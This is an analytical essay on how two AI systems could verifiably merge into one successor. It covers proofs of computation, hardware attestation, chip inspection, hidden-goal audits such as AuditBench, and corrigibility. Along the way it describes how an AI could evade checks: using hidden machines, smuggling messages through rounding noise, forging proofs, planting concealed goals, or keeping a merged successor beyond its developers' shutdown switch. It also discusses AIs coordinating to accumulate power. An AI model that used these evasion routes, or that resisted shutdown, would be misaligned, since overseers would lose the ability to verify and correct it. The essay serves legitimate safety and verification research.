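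The merger code swapped the tokens and transferred control of Rari, but none of its listed steps specified who should pay for a future theft. When the question came up, the victims had already lost their money and needed the votes of people who would have to pay. The merger was an incomplete contract between groups that still had separate interests, much like an ordinary corporate merger.

A and B's successor would have less to argue about. If a thief took resources worth 20 units from factories that used to belong to B, the successor would have 100 units left. A's 62.5% share would fall from 75 units to 62.5, and B's 37.5% share from 45 to 37.5. The losses would be the same if the factories had belonged to A.

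## Can an AI check which code another machine is running?

The shares and penalties that A and B write into S, the program for their joint successor, only matter if the successor really runs S. Each AI has to check three separate claims:

1. The file they are both looking at is S, and S behaves as they expect.
2. The machine in front of them is running that file.
3. Neither of them is running anything else, anywhere.

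A and B can quickly check whether they have the same file by comparing *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any character in the file changes. But they need a proof to work out how S behaves, and evidence about the physical machine to find out what code it is running.

Checking that nothing else is running is the hardest part. If A has a hidden second machine, it can pass every test on the first and break its promises with the second. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations implies that reading A's code may then achieve nothing.

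If B knew A's total computing power, it could keep all of A's computers busy. Suppose A owns 100 computers and needs 60 of them to run S. B can ask A to spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. If A returns as many answers as 40 computers can produce, it has no computers left to run a secret program. But if A really owns 105 computers, five are free and B can't tell from the answers, so B still has to count A's computers. A might also free up computers by discovering a faster way to solve the puzzles.

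### Proving what the program does

To prove that S behaves properly, A and B first write a *specification*, an exact statement of what S must do. One line might be "if only A transfers its resources, act as A would have acted". Then one of them uses a language such as Lean to write a proof that S meets the specification. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof.

AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Duclaux and colleagues' 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents, took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. The kernel checked every theorem, so they didn't have to trust anything the agents wrote, but they did have to trust ten of their own definitions and an existing library of formal logic.

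Machine-checked proofs suit two AIs that distrust each other. A can write the whole proof, and B only has to run the proof checker's kernel and read the definitions and the final theorem. B should read them very carefully, because if the definition of "all of A's resources" leaves out rented computers, even a correct proof won't cover them.

The programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied are also tiny compared with S. If S includes a large neural network, A and B can confirm that it contains the weights they agreed on, but they may not be able to determine S's goals from those weights.

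Even a complete proof about S shows only what will happen if a machine carries out the code correctly, and a chip with a hidden extra circuit may not. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, separates claims about code from claims about hardware unusually clearly. The system is meant to let an AI company prove which model wrote a reply, and Song labels each technical claim as checked in Lean, proved on paper, measured or assumed. For example, an honest company will pass the test as long as its chips' rounding errors stay within stated limits. No theorem about the protocol can establish how real chips round, so Song measured about 3.8 million pieces of computation from five models, and none failed. That is good evidence about those chips, but it doesn't rule out a chip designed to behave differently on a particular day.

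### Watching the machine being built

In secure joint construction, A and B check the hardware directly by watching the successor's machine being built. This works only if they can understand every part they see. Chips are the obvious difficulty, because a modern chip has billions of transistors and may come from a factory that neither AI controls.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary. The adversary could slip a malicious component into a design that the chipmaker bought from somebody else, alter the impurities that control how a transistor behaves, or swap the silicon inside the finished package. Software updates can't fix any of these. A and B may therefore have to start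 by building a chip factory, which would make this the slowest method and probably the most expensive.

The AIs can save some inspection by building several identical machines, choosing one at random to keep and taking the others apart. If one of them has tampered with a single machine out of seven, it escapes detection only if that machine is the one kept. If it has tampered with more than one, the inspectors are certain to open a tampered machine.

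In the running example, A gets 75 units from an honest merger and 60 if the merger falls through. Suppose a tampered successor would give A all 120. With n machines, tampering with one gives A an average of 60 + 60/n units, which is less than 75 if n is at least five. B has more to gain from tampering, since it gets only 45 units from an honest merger and 30 without a merger. Tampering gives B an average of 30 + 90/n, so deterring both takes at least seven machines.

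The method wastes six machines out of seven, which is acceptable for a small computer but far too wasteful for a data centre. It also assumes that the inspectors can recognise tampering, that neither AI can predict which machine will be chosen, and that nobody alters the chosen machine afterwards.

For a data centre, A and B could open a random sample of chips instead. If 1% of the chips are bad, opening 300 finds at least one about 95% of the time. But if A needs only one bad chip among 10,000, opening 300 finds it just 3% of the time.

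### Signed reports from the hardware

B can also check a machine without visiting it by using *attestation*, evidence of which software a machine is running, usually signed by the hardware. In a typical design, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads.
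3. B sends the machine a fresh random number, so that A can't replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. B checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of S.

Attestation is fast (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), but it requires trust in the manufacturer and in the protected part of the chip. Song adds that it depends on the chip's built-in software and on the chip not leaking its secrets through signals such as timing or power use. It also works only on chips that support it.

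Researchers have broken attestation on current chips. B is more vulnerable to this than most customers because the chip sits in A's building, and A has a motive to extract the key and all the time it needs.

Attestation would be much more useful on chips that A and B had made together. They could install the keys while both were watching, and the signatures would later show what each chip was running without another inspection. This would help if the machines ended up near different stars. B would still learn nothing about chips it didn't know existed.

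A timing test can do something similar without a secret key. B writes a program that takes ten seconds on the kind of chip A claims to have, and at least twenty on any known machine imitating that chip. The program generates a secret and uses it to start an encrypted conversation with B. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, B is probably talking to its own program on a real chip. The other possibility is that A has faster hardware than B knows about, which again raises the question of A's total computing power.

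### Proofs of computation

A machine can also attach a mathematical proof to each answer, showing that a particular program produced it. B can check the proof without having access to the machine or relying on a chipmaker to be honest.

The prover, in this case A's machine, first rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations. It then *commits* to all the intermediate values by publishing a short fingerprint that fixes them. The verifier sends random challenges, and a prover whose equations don't hold will almost certainly fail one. Checking a claim about a sum of around a billion terms, for example, takes only about 30 short rounds. A *zero-knowledge* proof does all this without revealing the private data.

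Anybody can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, according to Xia and colleagues, but producing one takes much longer. They report that zkLLM, an early system for large models, took close to 15 minutes to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, another system takes two to four minutes to prove one step of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. AI chips are designed for numbers 8 or 16 bits long, while many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, and the proof has to account for every intermediate value.

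Proving time is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token. Some of the speedup comes from a faster graphics chip, and some may come from proving a different statement, since Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. A and B don't need to hide the successor's weights from each other, because they both know S. At Sable's speed, a model with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 0.02 seconds of proving per token.

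This is still a lot of computing to do continuously. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient full-proof system Song knew of, takes about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server to process the same prompt. A machine that proved everything this way would spend about 99% of its computing time on proofs. A joint successor wouldn't normally have to prove everything, since A and B will have shut down and nobody will be waiting for the proofs. The extra computing matters more if A and B end up as two machines that go on checking each other.

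Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the computation that proofs require, and both give up something that a merger needs. Song's system proves only a random sample of the work. With its default settings it takes 315 samples, and a company could fake just under half the computation and still pass. Reducing that to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. Song chose generous limits because companies cheat to save money, usually in crude ways such as substituting a cheaper model. But A isn't trying to save money, and it might need only one false instruction to a bank or a factory, which a random sample could miss.

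The other way is to replace the cryptographic assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the lightweight method commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals whichever values the verifier asks for, at about 0.007 milliseconds each. The lightweight method relies on "separability", roughly the assumption that different models produce clearly different internal values. This assumption is reasonable for catching a company that has swapped one model for another. It is much less reassuring if A has changed the agreed model only so that it responds to a secret phrase, because the two versions could look almost identical the rest of the time.

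Song says that even a full proof shows only that the company has a valid record of the computation, not which chip did the work. A could therefore run S, send B a valid proof and still use a different program to run its factories.

One possible remedy is to put a simple controller on each factory that obeys only instructions accompanied by a valid proof. The controller wouldn't need to be powerful, since Song's proof checker takes about ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor to check one kind of 8-megabyte proof. B would have to inspect the controllers, but they are far simpler than an AI. They would stop another program from running a factory only if B knew the factory existed.

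### Re-running the work

Since A and B both know S, B can also check A's machine by repeating some of its work. A logs all of the machine's inputs and outputs, and B runs S on a few of the inputs and compares the results. A check takes about as much computation as the original work, so checking 1% of the work adds about 1% to the total.

But A could write a false log. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to prevent this, intended for countries that want to verify an agreement about AI. It sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and does the following:

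1. It hashes all the data passing in and out, and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
2. The data centre's owner stores the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The owner sends the data to a separate secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and re-runs the computation. The inspector never sees the data itself.

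The owner can't change the log afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. The owner also worries that the inspector's equipment might leak secrets, so a passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device, excluding the owner's storage, to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

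If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one with 96% probability, regardless of how much traffic there is. Such checks are very good at catching a data centre that regularly does forbidden work. But if only one record in a million is false, they will find one only about 0.3% of the time.

Re-running a language model also doesn't always give the same answer, because models choose many of their words at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently. The checker therefore has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest machine can hide messages in them.

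*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) measured how much hidden data this lets through. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the checker limited hidden messages to less than 0.5% of the traffic while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of honest output. A thief who could otherwise have smuggled out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. But that limit still allows up to about 5 gigabytes a day, and a password takes only a few bytes. The method is therefore much better at protecting a large model than at stopping A from sending a short message to a hidden copy of itself.

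Logging the traffic on a data centre's cables makes it hard to get the results of secret computation out, but doesn't prevent the computation itself. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computers from their design's scope.

### Counting the chips

B has to search for undeclared computers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses how governments might do this. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites and check for hidden rooms by comparing each data centre with its plans, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities. Cameras could show whether anybody removes chips. Satellites could photograph buildings in infrared, and investigators could follow up odd explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations.

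Large data centres are fairly easy to find this way, but small ones are harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if a country spread its chips across many small sites, it might still work to track the chips as they change hands (a chain of custody) or to encourage whistleblowers.

A chain of custody needs an accurate starting count. If the world's factories have made 10 million suitable chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them, 100,000 are missing. Some will be broken or lost in a warehouse, but B can't tell which ones.

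Whistleblowers would probably help B less than they help governments. A secret data centre run by people needs builders, electricians and accountants, any of whom might object and report it. If copies of A do all this work, they have no reason to report it, because they share A's goal.

These plans also have a different aim from B's. Most are designed to catch large training runs, but running a copy of an AI takes much less hardware than training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms keep increasing what a small amount of computing can do, and that developers can combine scattered computers for one large job. The paper estimates that the more effective checks will take at least two years to develop, and says the mechanisms are unlikely to withstand a superintelligent AI that is trying to subvert them, which is what B would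 face.

B may not need to find everything. With the penalty described earlier, a 38% chance of discovery is enough to remove B's own gain from hiding 18 units, and a similar penalty could discourage A. Satellites and inspectors might well have that good a chance of finding a large data centre. They offer much less protection against a small hidden copy of A that could one day take over the successor.

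### When the cryptography is weaker than it looks

Attestation, logging and proofs of computation all rely on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Two days before the announcement, NIST (2026), the US agency that publishes those standards, said it remained confident in them.

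The statement doesn't name the weak algorithms, so outsiders have been looking for clues in advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) quotes the NSA's list of things to look out for, which includes *pairing-based* cryptography and most of the smaller *elliptic curves*, whose points are easy to combine but supposedly very hard to separate. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that the widely used 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA already recommended larger curves before the discovery and its list might have looked the same anyway. Garrett also points out that an algorithm missing from the NSA's approved list isn't necessarily insecure.

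If Valsorda is right, some proofs of computation could be forged. Many proof systems use elliptic curves to commit to a computation's intermediate values. A prover who could work out how the curve points are related could find a second set of values that matches the same commitment, and so produce a convincing proof of something false. Similarly, an AI that could forge a chip's signature could fake an attestation report for a machine that doesn't exist.

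Other proof systems build their commitments from hashes instead of elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues describe these systems as plausibly safe against quantum computers, and Song's system also commits to the model's weights with hashes. They take a lot of computation. In one case that Xia and colleagues cite, committing to about 270 million values and proving a claim about them took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor. A and B would still have a good reason to use them.

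A proof only has to be impossible to forge until B has relied on it, so an attack invented next year can't undo a merger that A and B checked honestly today. Encrypted secrets have to stay safe for much longer. The NSA warns, in a passage Valsorda quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If A and B exchange encrypted secrets and then fail to merge, either might be able to read the other's years afterwards.

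B should worry most that A may be better at mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI each knew about weaknesses that the public didn't, and A could likewise know about weaknesses that B doesn't. A's forged proofs would then pass every test B knew how to run. B can reduce this risk by requiring different kinds of evidence, such as a hash-based proof from a machine whose construction it also watched, so that A would have to defeat both the mathematics and the physical inspection.

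## Can the goals of a trained neural network be read and combined?

Suppose B has dealt with all of this. It watched the joint successor's machine being built, the attestation reports match, and it knows exactly which program is running. If that program is a neural network, B has a list of many billions of numbers but may still not know what the network will try to do.

The main objection to Dai's 2019 post about how easily AIs could coordinate is that it may not be possible to read and combine the goals of a trained network. Nobody writes a utility function for today's AIs. Developers train a network by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs score well. (Researchers usually call these numbers weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in a joint goal.) One reader of the post argued that even if very advanced AIs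 behave as if they maximise a utility function, the function may be somewhere inside the network in a form that is hard to write down.

Dai had expected this objection and offered merged utility functions only as an example. Dai also thought the AIs might not need to write anything down. Each could isolate the part of its network that encodes its values, and the successor could maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. But A and B would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights.

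An AI's values might be too tangled up with the rest of the network to isolate. Dai expected such an AI to lose out to others that are nearly as intelligent but have separable values, since those could gain by merging. An AI that starts without an explicit goal might also acquire one as it improves itself. Dai's most general argument, which doesn't depend on utility functions, is that AI designers can search a much larger range of minds than biological evolution did, and some of those minds will be far better than people at coordinating. Designers will look for them because coordination is such an advantage.

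Another reader doubted that last step, pointing out that evolution hasn't made every organism cooperative, because an organism does even better if it takes the benefits of cooperation without cooperating itself. Dai answered that the argument was about cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual. That is a fair answer, but such a mechanism usually has to check what the other side will do, so B still has to understand A's network.

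Most of these replies are predictions about AIs that don't exist yet, but researchers can already test whether a network has something like a utility function they can extract.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The obvious way to recover a model's utility function is to offer it many choices and find the number for each outcome that best fits those choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two outcomes and asked the model which it preferred. The researchers asked every question with the outcomes in both orders, since the order can affect the answer.

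Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the fitted utility of each outcome is a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve for outcome X has a mean μ(X) and a variance σ²(X), and the model prefers X to Y with probability

P(X over Y) = Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the two means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the outcome with the higher mean about 84% of the time.

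This formula fitted larger models better. One test checked for cycles, where a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to ranking gambles by their expected utility, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

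Mazeika and colleagues also found some support for Dai's idea of isolating the values. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the numbers a network computes when processing a description of it. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe only shows that the information is somewhere in the network, and the rest of the network may make little use of it.

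The fitted utilities don't settle the argument about scales, either, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The fitted utilities of larger models also resembled each other more. This similarity may not make a merger easier, because two AIs can give identical answers and still have opposed goals. For example, if each AI prefers its own survival to the other's, both will choose the option "you survive".

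A bigger problem is that the numbers change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed a lot. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions, but it did so in none of them when given no context.

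A joint successor depends on these exchange rates because it will constantly trade some of one thing for more of another. Suppose A values a library at 10 parks when it writes news and at 24.7 parks when it writes for Reddit. Giving up 15 parks for a library would then be worthwhile at the Reddit rate but not at the news rate, and the successor won't be writing for either audience.

Some of this variation may be role-play. A model writing a video script writes in the voice of the person in the video and may be predicting what that person would want. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate such predictions from the model's own preferences, which B would have to do before it could put A's preferences into S.

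Even a stable utility function may not drive a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing about the sponsor.

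Entries written for outcomes the models preferred won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, so the models did not appear to work harder for those outcomes. They had room to improve, because entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well. The models did respond to the sponsor in some cases. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

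So a utility function can predict nearly all of a model's answers without describing anything the model works towards. If B copied A's fitted utility function into the joint successor, the successor might pursue it much more seriously than A did.

Models do show preferences when the choice determines what they have to do next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models preferred the short version of a task more strongly when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since training often rewards models for doing tedious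 work. These are probably real dispositions, but knowing that A dislikes alphabetical sorting would help B very little in predicting what A would do with 120 units of output.

### Looking for a hidden goal

All these studies assume that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. B also has to worry that A has planted a goal in the successor's network and trained the network to hide it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often an AI investigator can find a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made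 ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. That tool drops the chat format, so that the model continues a piece of text, and uses a second model to write many different openings. Neither method involves looking inside the network.

Tools that look inside the network were less useful. They read or change its *activations*, the numbers it computes while it works. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, the average success rate with these tools was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models that had learned from example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a stronger method to train the models not to confess, the tools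 reduced the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the scepticism in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 14 of 16 with an *activation oracle*, a network that describes another network's activations in words. For the models that praised Anthropic's researchers, no tool for examining the network's internals helped. The investigator succeeded by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue to the behaviour.

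The investigator caused some of the failures itself. For example, one model cheated on programming problems, and a tool correctly pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model more than a year old, so a current one would probably do better. But a more capable A would also hide its goal better than these models, which had no plan to deceive anyone.

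In the running example, B has 30 units without a deal and gets 45 from an honest merger. If a hidden goal planted by A would leave B with nothing, B should merge only if it thinks the chance of one is at most a third. If an audit catches 58% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm, B can merge after a clean result even if it put that chance as high as 54% before the audit. For the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%, which raises the limit only to 39%. Even 39% overstates the audit's value to B, because the investigator always made ten guesses and B wouldn't know whether any of them was right.

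How a behaviour is trained into a network also affects how easily B can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find each quirk with four tools for examining a network's internals. For most combinations of quirk and tool, success depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards.

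*Distillation*, in which a new network learns by imitating another's outputs, generally made the quirks much harder still to find. This is a problem for a merger, because imitating A and B is one of the most natural ways to train their successor. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

Newer tools describe activations in whole sentences. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions reveal information a model has but hasn't stated, whether a hint has misled it, and whether it has made something up without saying so. Their improved version of the tool did better on these tests and made fewer false claims. Training it for longer improved all the results at first but eventually made some of them worse.

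Finding one particular idea in a network seems easier than reading its whole goal. Anthropic used an investigator with interpretability tools to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 was treating its audits as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. B can't learn much from A's good behaviour in a test if A knows it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems also appear to be weakening.

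### Training a successor on an agreement

A and B could train a new network on goals they have agreed on in writing, without reading each other's old goals. The 2009 version of Dai's proposal allows this because it doesn't require S to have a utility function.

There is some evidence that networks can learn a behaviour from written descriptions of it. In AuditBench, training a model on 40,000 documents describing a behaviour was enough to produce it, without any example conversations to copy. The investigator also found these behaviours more easily than those learned from examples. If that holds for larger systems, a successor that learns from a written agreement may be easier to check than one that learns from examples.

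A and B could also act as a two-member assembly and train the successor on the choices they agree on. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using US census profiles, collected its preferences and retrained a model to match them. The model became less politically biased, and the change carried over to situations that weren't in the training.

The successor would still have to decide what the agreement means. A clause giving A's goal 62.5% of the output is useless unless the successor can judge what serves that goal and how well. Current models are unreliable at turning someone else's preferences into numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to estimate how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels, and for swapping one option for another. If someone would pay $200 for one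 hotel room and $150 for another, swapping the worse room for the better one should be worth $50 to them. The models' estimates had large, persistent inconsistencies, and no single utility function could reproduce a model's answers.

### Adding two reward models

Many developers already have something that looks like a utility function. A *reward model* is a network that scores an AI's answers, usually after learning from people's judgements, and developers use its scores to train the AI. If A's and B's developers have kept theirs, the successor could train on

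R(joint) = w × R(A) + (1 − w) × R(B)

This is very close to Dai's formula, and it is easy to do because each reward model takes an answer and returns a number. A and B don't have to extract anything from their own networks.

However, a reward model shows what A's developers rewarded, which may differ from what A ended up wanting. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and the models that avoid tedious work illustrate the difference. A's developers might welcome a merger based on the goal they meant to give A, but A might refuse it.

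Reward models also make mistakes, and a network trained on one for long enough tends to learn to exploit them. Suppose R(A) normally gives scores from 0 to 10 but gives 1,000 to one meaningless string of characters. If R(A) and R(B) were weighted equally, the successor would learn to produce that string regardless of its score from R(B), which would serve neither AI's goals.

### Why averaging parameters is not averaging goals

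Engineers regularly combine networks by averaging their parameters, and they call this *model merging*. Despite the name, it is very different from an AI merger.

Two AIs, A and B, could each have a tiny network that takes a number of paperclips and returns a utility. Suppose A's network multiplies the number by 2 twice, and B's multiplies it by −2 twice. Both return 4 utils per paperclip, so A and B have the same goal. But the average of 2 and −2 is 0, so a network with the averaged parameters multiplies by 0 twice and returns 0 utils for any number of paperclips. Averaging the two networks' outputs instead gives the correct 4 utils per paperclip.

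Large networks have a similar problem. An engineer can rearrange a network's internal units, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. The unit that does a certain job in A's network may therefore be in a different place in B's, and averaging the two networks would mix it with a unit that does something else.

Averaging works best when the networks started out as the same network. Two copies of one model, each given a little extra training on a different subject, can often be good candidates. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared starting point the most important condition for averaging and adds that the networks' internal units have to line up. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that engineers have to match up the units first when models have different starting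 points. Two AIs from rival companies might not even have the same number of parameters.

Researchers measure the damage with a *loss barrier*. They move in a straight line from one set of parameters to the other, find the point where the network's error is highest, and compare that error with the average error at the two ends. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier rises the longer two models train separately, although it stayed moderate under a training method that limits how far the parameters move. *Model Merging* (2026) cites evidence that related networks may have no simple low-error path between them if they work by different mechanisms. Even a shared starting point doesn't guarantee any benefit when merging. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers averaged a reward model with the network they had trained it from,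 and no mixture predicted people's preferences better than the reward model alone.

Averaging parameters comes close to averaging goals in one special case. *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that averaging the parameters of value models, which predict how much reward a piece of text will receive, can approximate combining their predictions. The paperclip example suggests why. If each network multiplied only once, one by 3 and the other by 5, the averaged network would multiply by 4, and its output would be the average of theirs. Networks that have moved only slightly from a shared starting point probably behave a little like this.

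A low loss barrier also shows only that the averaged network still does well on the test data. A and B care most about situations where their goals conflict, and the test data may contain no such situations.

### Merging with an AI that people can switch off

A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Dai pointed out in a 2019 post that such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way.

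Suppose A's developers can switch A off, while B lets nobody switch it off. If the developers can also switch off the joint successor, people B has no reason to trust can stop it from pursuing B's goal. If they can't, A has handed all its resources to a machine outside their control, which a corrigible AI is supposed to avoid.

A weighted sum of the two AIs' goals doesn't give a sensible compromise. Suppose the developers order a shutdown, and obeying is worth 100 utils under AI A's goal, while staying on is worth 150 under AI B's. With equal weights, the merged successor stays on. It would obey only when B had less at stake than A, so the shutdown switch would fail when the developers needed it most.

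B might still accept a working switch if the merger is valuable enough. It gets 45 units from the merger and 30 without it, so if a shutdown would leave its goal with nothing, B gains on average as long as the chance of a shutdown is below one third. If A gave B all 30 of the extra units, B would accept any chance below one half. A merger between a corrigible AI and an incorrigible one is therefore possible, but A has to give B more of the extra units the more likely A's developers are to use the switch.

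Two corrigible AIs with different developers would also have to decide who can shut down their merged successor. Suppose each group of developers has an independent 20% chance of wanting a shutdown. If either group can order one, the chance of a shutdown is 36%, and each group can destroy the other's investment. If both have to agree, the chance falls to 4%, but a group that sees a problem can't stop the successor unless the other group agrees.

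An AI that can't merge may fall behind those that can, so Dai concluded that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. There is some evidence that incorrigible AIs could arise unintentionally. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values, though the researchers stress this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

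Another forum writer is less worried, because current AIs can't merge and their ability to coordinate will probably improve gradually. People would then see power concentrating in groups of AIs before the harm became extreme, and could pull back. This is plausible while people still control the computers. But a developer that refused to let its AI merge would fall behind any rival that allowed it, so the developers would need an enforceable agreement with each other.

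## Would a merged AI escape the internal costs of a large company?

An AI gains more from merging if the joint successor can keep growing without the waste that usually comes with size. Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI-run companies could grow this way even without merging anyone's utility functions.

Size has advantages. A large company spreads fixed costs, such as designing a chip, over more sales. It also benefits from bringing monopolies in different industries under one owner. Suppose A owns a region's only coal mine and B owns its only power station. Each unit of coal makes one unit of electricity and costs nothing extra to dig. Customers buy 30 × (4 − price) units of electricity, which is 30 units at a price of 3 or 60 units at a price of 2. A earns most by charging 2 for coal, and B then earns most by selling electricity at 3. They sell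 30 units, so A earns 60 and B earns 30. A single owner would give the power station its coal at cost, sell 60 units at 2 and earn 120, and customers would pay less. These figures match those in the running example.

Companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than headcount. Dai thought nearly all of these costs came from differences in values. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, the company would have no office politics, need no audits, and get honest answers just by asking. When A and B are separate, B has a reason to understate what coal is worth to it, but copies of A have no reason to mislead each other. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy.

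Escaping a large company's internal costs requires much less than a merger. The workers can be copies of one AI that are all loyal to one person, so nobody has to find utility functions inside neural networks or combine them. However, loyal copies only remove conflict within what one person owns. If one company employs copies of A and its rival employs copies of B, the two companies still have to trade, fight or merge. The original AI also has to be loyal, because copying an AI with a hidden goal copies the goal too.

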